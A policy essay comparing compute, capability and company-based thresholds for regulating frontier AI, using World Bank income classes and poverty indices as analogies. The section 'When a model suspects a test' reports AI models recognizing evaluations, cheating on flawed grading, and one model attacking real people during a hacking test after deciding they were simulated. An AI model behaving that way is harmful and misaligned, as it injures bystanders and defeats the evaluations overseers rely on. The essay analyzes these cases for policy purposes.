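California received similar advice before it passed SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends training compute over other measures of cost, but for most purposes it advises combining compute with other measures, such as a model's effects after release. It also says governments should be able to replace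 a measure that stops working, not just change the number. SB 53, which became law three months after the report, still defines a frontier model by compute alone.

Hooker recommends replacing compute with a risk index made up of several measures, so that an error in one does less damage. Hooker would also set the threshold at a percentile of the models released that year, so that it adjusts automatically as models improve.

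A percentile threshold suits a law meant to track the frontier, because it always selects the highest-scoring models. It is less suitable for a law meant to prevent a fixed level of harm. If every model became twice as dangerous, a rule covering the top 2 percent would cover the same share as before. The result also depends on how many models people release. If there are 1,000 models in a year, the top 2 percent is 20 models. If hobbyists publish another 1,000 small variants of existing models, the rule covers 40, although nothing has changed at the frontier. A developer planning a training run also wouldn't know where the threshold would be.

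Averaging different dangers is a more basic problem. Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 1 on how much they could help with biological weapons, hacking and escaping human control. The table compares two invented models.

| | Biological weapons | Hacking | Escaping control | Average | Geometric mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
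| Model B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.42 on the average, the regulator would examine Model B and ignore Model A, even though Model A is much more useful to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Model A's low scores on hacking and escaping control offset its high score on biology. Giving biology less weight would lower Model A's total further, to 0.30 if biology counted for 20 percent and the other two for 40 percent each.

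The geometric mean makes this worse. It suits development because long lives don't make up for having no schools, so a low score in one area should lower a country's overall score. With dangers, the high score matters, because a model that could help kill a million people is no safer for being bad at hacking. A formula copied from the HDI would still give that model a lower danger score for its weak hacking.

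The regulator could use the highest score instead, which amounts to setting a separate test for each danger and acting if a model fails any of them. This would catch Model A but produce more false alarms. If ten independent tests each wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless models, about 40 percent of harmless models would fail at least one. The UN's rule of two out of three would reduce the false alarms but let Model A through again.

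An average would also give developers an easy way to lower their scores. A company whose model was slightly over the threshold could get under it by making the model worse at hacking, without reducing its knowledge of biology. The World Bank staff who changed China's score in *Doing Business* likewise looked for the entries that were easiest to alter.

Averaging the dangers into one index would do little harm if they rose and fell together. But they would then mostly follow general capability, and the index would add about as little to a measure of capability as the HDI adds to income across all countries. A broader measure is most useful when one danger grows faster than the others, but that is also when an average is most misleading.

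A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong would tie developers' safety commitments to their models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One possible commitment is to spend a minimum share of computing power on safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives 25 percent as an example. An index score has an advantage over training compute here because the threshold would not need a separate adjustment for algorithmic efficiency.

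A composite score would still be a single number, and it would measure general capability rather than danger. A model built mainly for biology or hacking could have an unremarkable total. Nobody can calculate the score before the model exists. Epoch AI also re-estimates its scores as it adds new models and tests, much as the UNDP revised the HDI, so a model released below the threshold could be above it a few months later.

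## Can rules be tied to measured capabilities or to companies instead?

In 1981, Amartya Sen wrote about the difference between two ways of identifying poor people. An aid agency can use a family's income to estimate what the family can afford, or it can send an interviewer to find out whether the house has a toilet and whether the children go to school. Using income is much cheaper, but a visit comes closer to measuring what the agency cares about.

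The best-known measure based on such visits is the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which the UNDP and a research center at Oxford have published since 2010. It draws on national surveys in which interviewers ask thousands of households about ten deprivations. Two concern health and two concern schooling, and each of these counts for one sixth. The other six, such as having no electricity or no safe drinking water, count for one eighteenth each. People count as poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least one third.

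A family with an undernourished child, a dirt floor, a wood fire for cooking and no electricity scores 1/6 + 3/18 = 1/3 on the MPI, so it counts as poor. If the house gets electricity, the score falls to 5/18 and the family no longer counts as poor. The MPI has weights and a cut-off, as composite indices do, but it adds up things that one household lacks.

The two methods can produce very different poverty rates. In the MPI's first edition, about 90 percent of Ethiopians were poor by the MPI and 39 percent by the World Bank's income line of $1.25 a day. In Tanzania, 65 percent were poor by the MPI and 89 percent by the income line. Some of the difference comes from where each method sets its cutoff, but no single change to the income line would have matched the MPI's rates in both countries.

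A national household survey typically costs more than a million dollars, takes months of fieldwork, and is repeated every three to five years at best. For some countries, recent editions of the index use surveys about ten years old. In early 2025 the United States ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, one of the index's two main sources, while some surveys were still under way. The World Bank can update nearly every country's income class each July because it doesn't have to wait for new household surveys.

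AI regulators face a similar choice. They can test what a model does, or look only at the company that built it, instead of counting the operations used to train it.

### How a capability-based trigger works

A capability-based trigger is a rule that applies when tests show that a model can do specified things. Anthropic uses its own Responsible Scaling Policy to decide which models need stronger safeguards, and the policy works largely this way. Its treatment of biological weapons in 2025 is a well-documented example.

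Anthropic first had to define the danger precisely enough to test for it. The criterion in its policy was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. A criterion like "dangerous knowledge of biology" would have been too vague, because every biology textbook contains some dangerous knowledge.

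Anthropic then needed a test, but it couldn't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so it used substitutes. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had ordinary internet access, and another also had the model with its safeguards removed. Experts then graded the plans.

The third decision was which result would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement in the plans would mean significant additional risk, and that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. The group without the model scored 25 percent on average and the group with it scored 63 percent, an improvement of about 2.5 times. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of 11 to 13 points. True averages of 20 and 70 percent were quite possible, and would have meant an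 improvement of 3.5 times.

Finally, somebody has to decide who runs the tests and when. Anthropic ran its tests before release, with outside experts' help on some. Although this trial's result was within the acceptable limit, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but it still tests for particular dangers. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card (technical report) that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 has sections on biological threats, autonomy and hacking, as well as a report by METR.

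A company can change its own pass mark or overrule a test result, as Anthropic did to be more cautious. A law would need a pass mark that holds up when a developer disputes it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring dangerous abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, let alone loss of control. Under the framework, a federal center would develop the methods later with the companies whose models would be measured.

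This is a serious objection to a law that depends on test scores today. It is weaker against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which already contain a form of capability trigger. They require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and each developer sets its own capability thresholds. The states then only have to check that the company did what it promised, though a company can choose to promise little.

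### Late, narrow and half-hearted tests

By the time a model is worth testing, its developer has spent most of the money and may already be using early versions in its own research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists this among the changes that existing practices for managing risk have not kept up with. Testing at several points during training would help, but each round takes time, and a test just before release can't undo what the model has already done inside the company.

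Tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A model could pass every test for biology and hacking and still be unusually good at manipulating the officials who oversee it. Compute thresholds do better in this respect, because they select very large models for scrutiny without anyone having to guess what is wrong with them.

A low score can also mean that the tester didn't try very hard. Much of what a model can do depends on "scaffolding", the software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary, notes AISI's finding that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing the frontier. Even allowing more attempts makes a large difference. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5 percent of attempts, each independent of the others. With one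 attempt per system it succeeds on 5 percent of them. With ten attempts, it succeeds on

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

If the cutoff were 20 percent, a tester who allowed one attempt would clear this model and a tester who allowed ten would flag it. Attackers can try as often as they can afford to, so the ten-attempt result better reflects the danger. But testing with ten attempts costs up to ten times as much, and a developer testing its own model has little commercial reason to pay for it.

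### When a model suspects a test

Household surveys have a similar problem, because a family that expects aid may not mention its savings. AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation examines how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat or cause harm, not how capable it is.

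A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure separately whether this awareness influenced the model's choices, using tools that read its internal states. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

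A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nobody real will get hurt. AISI saw the second pattern after Mythos 5, during a hacking test in July 2026, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

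In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious way to cheat, then repeated it with one extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behavior. The extra line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and the author calls the results very tentative.

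On a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. But when peralice tried Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task whose grading happened to be flawed, it exploited the flaws. Peralice's impression was that, outside the traps, the two models exploit weak grading about equally. A rule that allowed cheating up to 20 percent of the time on that benchmark would have passed Fable 5.2 and failed Opus 5.5 because of a difference that mostly disappears elsewhere.

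Even experts with access to the models can't always tell why a newer model behaves better in tests. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in tests based on the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the tests.

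All of this evidence concerns how models behave, while a capability-based trigger depends on what they can do. To escape such a trigger, a model would have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and none of these findings shows Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2 doing that. The uncertainty created by test awareness matters most for a rule that exempts a capable model because it seems well behaved. Test awareness is also a warning sign for capability-based rules, but so far it hasn't been shown to make them fail.

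### Replies to the problem

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results support this, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The recommendation doesn't help when a model behaves well but suspects a test, because the evaluator is still unsure what the model would do if it didn't suspect one.

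Evaluators can also keep some tests secret. The AI Futures Project suggests including private benchmarks in any capability measure the government uses, to make the measure harder to game. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the questions, but a model may still recognize the style of a test it has never seen.

A third reply is to put outside evaluators inside the companies, where they can see how models behave in ordinary work as well as in tests. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would send government evaluators into AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).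 The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Evaluators with this kind of access could catch much that a pre-release test would miss, including a developer's own half-hearted testing. But they need the company's cooperation unless a law guarantees their access, and someone still has to decide which companies must admit them.

The AI Futures Project's preferred system would go further and have outside assessors estimate the risk itself. The group gives a 1 percent existential risk per month as an example of a limit. This is less strict than it sounds, because a company that ran exactly that risk every month would run a total risk of about 11 percent over a year. Two honest assessors would also probably struggle to agree on whether a company was at 0.5 percent or 2 percent. The group concedes that such assessments are subjective, and that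 a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or mishandle them.

Realistic testing can be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access in the July test because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by October 1 it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions seem sensible, but a more closed environment probably looks more like a test. If a law had required a hacking test before every release, a pause like this could have delayed releases or forced the regulator to waive the test.

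### Regulating the company

An entity-based trigger depends on features of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending, so it doesn't require testing models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, policy writer Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using such a trigger to regulate the few companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, whatever the size of their models.

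Their main argument is that much of the danger comes from how a company operates. Its security affects both whether thieves can steal a model's parameters and the risk from models it uses internally and never sells. Rules for individual models are awkward to apply to these risks, and regulators would also have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that wouldn't matter under an entity-based rule, which would cover the company and hence all of its models.

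Ball had argued earlier, in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that compute thresholds encourage gaming. Compute costs money, so developers want to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Companies generally want to grow, however, which gives them a reason not to stay under a size threshold. Ball's example of a size-based rule is the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates larger banks more strictly.

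The French firms that stop at 49 employees are a counterexample, and Ball acknowledges that economists have documented many incentive problems with size thresholds. But a small firm gains little by hiring a fiftieth worker, while an AI company about to reach $500 million in revenue would have to turn away customers to stay below that threshold, and few would do so to avoid publishing a safety framework.

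Ball now works at OpenAI, according to the list of contributors in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, and so has an interest in this debate. Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the proposal, though, because an entity-based rule would certainly cover OpenAI, and Ball made the proposal before joining the company.

Revenue alone can't identify an AI company, since a revenue threshold would also cover supermarkets and airlines. An entity-based rule must also define the relevant activity. A draft statute by Ball defines "frontier AI research and development" and makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the fine-tuned version. Definitions like these bring back some of the disputes about counting. If a company spends $2 billion on data centers and uses half of their capacity to serve customers, its accountants have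 to decide how much of the $2 billion to count as research spending.

### The investors' case for revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that revenue should determine which companies the rules cover. They want rules to spare startups, which can't afford large legal departments. A company with high revenue can pay for compliance and has already shown that people use its product.

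Much of their case is against thresholds based on the *cost* of training, and this part is convincing. They cite a DeepSeek model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on a million worked examples written by another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000. Counting all the research by Meta and DeepSeek behind it would bring the total closer to $1 billion. The model would therefore fall below a $100 million threshold by a factor of more than 100,000 or exceed it about tenfold, depending on which costs the law counts.

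Their evidence against compute thresholds is weaker. They rely heavily on a 2023 proposal to require approval for models with more than a billion parameters, a limit that soon became absurdly low. But that limit was on model size and was very low to begin with, so we can infer little from it about how quickly 10²⁶ FLOP will become outdated.

a16z invests in AI startups, which would be worth less if they had to spend more on compliance. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why the essay is about who can afford a rule and says very little about whose models are dangerous. These can come apart completely. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling anything. A revenue threshold of any size would have exempted it.

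American bank regulation shows how a size threshold can miss a dangerous case. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced stricter federal standards until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and collapsed the following March. Bad management was the immediate cause, but the Federal Reserve's review concluded that weaker standards had made supervision less effective.

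The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also advised against generic developer-level thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues object that the usual measures of company size don't reflect how the AI industry works. A company with few employees can build one of the world's most capable models, while a huge corporation may do no frontier work. They advise lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold to fit it. By that standard, revenue is a sensible basis for deciding who should pay for an annual audit, but a poor indicator of whose model might help someone make a weapon.

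SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the costlier duties. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's backers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits. Singer and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

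### Who would the federal bills cover?

Members of Congress have tried several combinations of these triggers. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The state laws have no such exclusion. The draft defined "large" developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, Roll Call reported. A company like Safe Superintelligence could have trained the world's largest model without having any duties under this draft, as long as it sold nothing.

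Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act closed part of that gap. In the July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised, Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit.
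- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, over the same period. It must also hire a licensed outside organization to assess its risks continuously.

The table applies California's law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act to four invented companies.

| Company | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | Largest training run | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
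|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | $3 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| B | $600 million | $0.9 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Large | Frontier developer |
| C | $200 million | $4 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | Large |
| D | $20 billion | $30 billion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered |

Adding research spending moves the heavier duties from Company B to Company C, which is probably the more advanced developer. Company A still avoids them because the bill requires both spending and revenue. Company D may have excellent models, but it has no duties under the bill because the bill's financial criteria apply only after one of a company's training runs has passed 10²⁶.

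The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Rising thresholds suit a law meant to follow the few largest developers. But the bill, like California's law, defines catastrophic risk as a fixed amount of harm, which calls for a compute threshold that falls as training methods improve. The definition in the July version of the bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) includes harm from developing, storing, using or releasing a model.

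Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, based on assessments by independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Both bills would therefore regulate models based on test results. But developers need to know whether to apply for a license before those tests happen, so "advanced" and "frontier" have to be defined by something they already know, such as compute or spending.

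The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the federal center for AI standards, set limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or on the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's most important feature. If either capability tests or input measures turned out to be unreliable, officials could switch to the other without a new law. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

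### Comparing the three triggers

How a law combines triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. Suppose that compute, capability and company triggers would each catch 80 percent of dangerous models, and that their mistakes are independent. A law that required all three would catch 0.8³, or 51 percent. A law that required any one would catch 1 − 0.2³, or 99 percent, but it would also cover many more harmless models. The FRONTIER Act's tiers mostly require triggers to be met together, since a company has to meet the compute test before its finances are considered. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, because an efficient startup could easily fall below both the compute and the revenue thresholds.

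The ratings in the table are rough judgments, and they assume a law that uses only one trigger.

| | Compute | Capability | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer know early? | Good. It can estimate the total before training. | Poor. Testers need a model. | Good. It can check its accounts. |
| Can outsiders check? | Poor. The developer holds most of the records. | Fair. They can repeat tests if they get access, but methods differ. | Good for revenue, fair for AI spending. |
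| Cost of applying the rule | Low | High, and tests can cause harm themselves | Low |
| Dangerous cases it misses | Capable models from efficient training | Dangers nobody tested for, and abilities the tester failed to bring out | Small companies, and rich ones with no sales |
| Resistance to gaming | Fair. Trimming a run near the line costs little. | Fair at best. Developers can test weakly or train for the test, and models may recognize it. | Good for revenue, fair for spending, which companies can reclassify. |

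## How far does the development precedent carry over to AI?

The best defence of compute thresholds is that regulators use them only to decide which models to look at first. Heim and Koessler make this case in the most detail.

### A filter and not a verdict

Heim and Koessler divide the regulation of general-purpose models into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to use to identify those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. Critics usually attack the choice of metric, but Heim and Koessler reply, in effect, that nobody can judge the metric without looking at the requirements. If a law banned all models above 10²⁵ FLOP, banning each harmless one would be a serious mistake. If the law requires only a notification and some tests, the tests should show that a harmless model is harmless, and its developer can then relax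 any security measures it took as a precaution. The law also exempts the far larger number of models that are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Other European law already works this way. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the systemic risks it creates. The biggest platforms are a sensible place to start looking for harm, even though a count of users doesn't measure it.

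This defence weakens the comparison with GDP. Kuznets objected to inferring a nation's welfare from its national income, and much of the later criticism of GDP is about the same inference. A compute threshold can lead to tests of the model, whereas a GDP ranking includes no later check on whether the French are in fact that much worse off than the Americans.

The comparison with IDA's income cut-off holds because that cut-off, like a compute threshold, is a filter. IDA's record is therefore a fair guide to how a filter behaves over several decades. It also shows that the second-stage assessment can end up deciding the outcome, a problem that defenders of compute thresholds rarely discuss. Mathiasen and colleagues think the World Bank judges creditworthiness too cautiously and so keeps countries with regular access to capital markets on IDA's list long after their incomes have passed the cut-off.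 An AI regulator equally cautious about test results might never let a developer drop its precautions.

The filter defence fits the EU's threshold, which a provider can contest, better than it fits California's SB 53, which has no official second stage.

The income rule closest to California's is in American trade law. Fantom and Serajuddin (2016), in *The World Bank's Classification of Countries by Income*, note that the US Trade Act requires the president to remove countries that the Bank classes as "high income" from a scheme of reduced tariffs. Heim and Koessler could still defend California's threshold on the grounds that its basic duties are light, as they recommend for a crude proxy, but they couldn't defend it as the first step of an inquiry.

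Small systems can also do serious harm, and a compute threshold will never cover them. The Dutch tax agency used a simple risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefits fraud. According to van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), the algorithm discriminated against minorities and low-income families, and the unjust debt collection that followed led to family separations and suicides. Heim and Koessler would answer that the harm came from how the agency used the algorithm, and that the EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply regardless of compute. The Dutch case is a good argument against relying on a compute threshold alone. Van der Geest would keep compute as one input among several, so they disagree less than it first appears.

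### Incentives to stay below

Countries near IDA's cut-off and developers near a compute threshold both have a reason to stay below it, but governments also have a reason to cross, because they can boast about a higher income status. Fantom and Serajuddin mention that Ghana set itself the goal of reaching middle-income status by 2015, and Bangladesh by 2021. An AI company may enjoy being called a frontier developer, but it can earn that reputation through its models' performance without reaching any particular number of operations. The pressure on developers is therefore probably more one-sided.

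Developers also have much more control over their training compute than governments have over national income. A developer can plan its compute to within a few percent, whereas a government can't decide what its country's income will be next year, and hardly any government would give up growth to save a few million dollars in loan charges. There is only weak evidence that countries hold down their reported incomes to keep IDA's loans, but that is little reason to expect developers not to hold their compute below a threshold.

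### Speed, numbers and checking

Income thresholds go out of date more slowly than fixed compute thresholds. Between 1976 and 2014, average world income per person rose from $1,623 to $10,779 in current dollars, a factor of 6.6. If the largest training runs quadruple every year, as they have since about 2010, they grow by the same factor in 16 months. IDA's income cut-off rises only with inflation, and by the World Bank's figures it fell from 17.4 percent of average world income to 10.3 percent over 35 years. At that rate of training-run growth, a fixed compute threshold would fall by the same proportion relative to the largest runs in under five months.

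Updates every July are therefore frequent enough for the World Bank but may not be for an AI regulator. Heim and Koessler thought American officials should check at least every couple of months whether their threshold needed changing. California's review is slower. For its first report, due by January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology accepted outside comments only until June 1, 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened the following month, and in December Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its models had used. The department can still consider both because it has to assess recent evidence itself.

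More people also help produce and check the Bank's figures. For most borrowing countries, a Bank economist who works on the country gathers the national accounts, a demographer estimates the population, and the regional chief economists review the result. The Bank keeps this work separate from its lending decisions and publishes the figures. AI developers calculate their own compute totals and mostly keep them private.

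Published figures can also be badly wrong. According to the World Bank, Jordan moved up an income class in July 2026 after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. The Bank reclassifies countries every year, so it can correct a mistake at the next update. But a developer trains a given model once, and nobody can withdraw the model's parameters if the developer publishes them.

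With 218 economies, researchers can also test whether income tracks the outcomes people care about. Fantom and Serajuddin found a rank correlation of −0.88 between GNI per capita and the share of people living on less than $2 a day, and of 0.80 between GNI per capita and the share of births attended by skilled health staff. There are too few frontier developers and too few AI disasters for a similar test of compute thresholds. But officials who oversee only ten companies can get to know each one, so they need a formula less than the World Bank does.

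### The cost of each kind of mistake

A regulator that uses a threshold can make two mistakes. It can miss a case that it should have caught, or raise a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a case near the threshold is one the regulator wants to catch, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

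For IDA, p is the probability that a country needs cheap loans. If IDA wrongly refuses, the country pays perhaps $8 million more over the life of a $100 million loan. If IDA wrongly lends, it has less money for other poor countries, and one of them loses a similar amount. M and F are therefore roughly equal, so IDA should lend when p is above one half. The cut-off should be near the income at which a country has about an even chance of needing the loans.

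For AI, the cost of missing a dangerous model (M) is probably much larger than the cost of examining a harmless one (F). Suppose that examining a harmless model wastes $2 million on tests and paperwork, and that one dangerous model in a hundred would cause a $10 billion disaster that an examination would have prevented. Missing a dangerous model then costs $100 million on average, so an examination is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2 percent.

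The earlier hypothetical example shows how to turn this probability into a threshold. In that example, models become dangerous once they are as capable as a typical model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but their efficiency varies by a factor of about three in either direction.

| Average cost of missing a dangerous model | Examine if the chance of danger is above | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 17% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
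| $100 million | 2% | 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

All the inputs are invented, so the middle row's closeness to the European threshold is not evidence for that threshold. The direction of the result is more reliable. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be well below the point where danger typically begins. In this example, a regulator that waited until danger was more likely than not would set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too high in every row.

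The best threshold is also not very sensitive to the size of the disaster. Making a miss a hundred times as harmful lowers it only about ninefold, because the chance of danger falls quickly as compute decreases. Two people whose estimates of the harm from an AI catastrophe differ a hundredfold could therefore still agree on a threshold to within a factor of ten.

They would need to agree about how good a proxy compute is, though. If efficiency typically varied by a factor of ten instead of three, the best threshold in the middle row would fall to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The best threshold is lower when the proxy is cruder, and a lower threshold covers many more developers, including some universities and small companies. This is probably the strongest reason to keep the duties light, as Heim and Koessler advise. If the duties cost ten times as much, at $20 million per false alarm, the best threshold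 in the middle row would rise to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The argument has some weak points. It assumes that examining a model does some good, but if a company only has to publish a short report, catching its model might prevent very little harm. Officials have limited time, so each extra harmless model takes attention away from dangerous ones, and false alarms do more harm as the threshold falls. M can also fall if society gets better at handling capable models, so Heim and Koessler treat improvements in algorithmic efficiency as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall.

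IDA also finds out about its mistakes more easily than a regulator using a compute threshold would. A country that IDA has wrongly cut off can complain, produce its accounts and ask to return, as Sri Lanka did. A developer whose dangerous model falls below the threshold has a strong incentive not to report it, and may not know that the model is dangerous.

### Why the income lines have lasted

People have criticized the World Bank's classes for years. Nielsen's *Classifications of Countries Based on Their Level of Development* (2011) found that the Bank, the IMF and the UNDP were all unclear about the reasoning behind their systems. Carnegie Council's *Do World Bank Country Classifications Hurt the Poor?* (2012) urged the Bank's next president to make re-evaluating the classes a priority. Fantom and Serajuddin, who worked at the Bank, then reviewed the system, interviewed its users and concluded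 that it should keep using GNI per capita.

There were good reasons to classify countries by income converted at exchange rates. Income figures exist for almost every country every year, unlike poverty rates. Converting incomes using local prices would be better in theory, but statisticians only collect those prices every few years, and each new round would reclassify many countries at once. The two methods also rank countries almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

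Parts of the system have survived through inertia. The line between lower-middle and upper-middle income comes from an old rule about which countries could take 17 years to repay their loans. The Bank no longer offers those terms, but it still uses the line. Fantom and Serajuddin recommended adjusting the lines by American inflation instead of average inflation across several large economies. Ten years later, the Bank still uses the average, which now includes China.

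The lines have also become harder to move because other organizations depend on them. The OECD uses them to decide which countries can receive official development aid, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria uses them when allocating money. If the Bank changed its method, some countries would lose aid even though their economies had not changed. Fantom and Serajuddin suggested running the old and new systems side by side for a few years to soften the effect.

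We can separate usefulness from inertia by asking what the Bank would choose if it were starting today. It would probably choose GNI per capita again, because no other measure has the same coverage, but it probably wouldn't set the same dollar thresholds. If the low-income threshold had stayed at the same share of average world income as in 1997, it would have been about $1,500 in 2015 instead of $1,045, and about 12 more countries would have counted as low-income.

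IDA's cut-off has lasted partly because the Bank relies on it less than it used to and has become more flexible about countries above it. Reviews of IDA's policy advised against raising the cut-off, on the grounds that this would hardly change demand for loans and might harm IDA's finances.

A threshold's long life is therefore weak evidence that it is set at the right level. The 10²⁶ figure has already outlived the executive order that introduced it, and three states have copied it. Each new use would make it harder to change, and it could spread to the courts as well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges might treat a model's training compute as a sign of how foreseeable its harm was.

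### Ways to repair a threshold

The World Bank has kept its income lines workable through four kinds of repair. The EU has versions of most of them, while California has few.

| Repair | Income lines | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexation | Automatic, for inflation | The Commission can amend the figure, but has no formula | Yearly review; only the legislature can change the figure |
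| Exceptions | Small states and countries in crisis can use IDA above the cut-off | Providers can contest; the Commission can designate models below the threshold | None |
| Second criteria | Creditworthiness | Annex XIII criteria, such as benchmark results and number of users | Revenue, but only for the heavier duties |
| Grace period | More than two years above the cut-off before IDA's terms harden | Two weeks to notify the Commission | None for compute |

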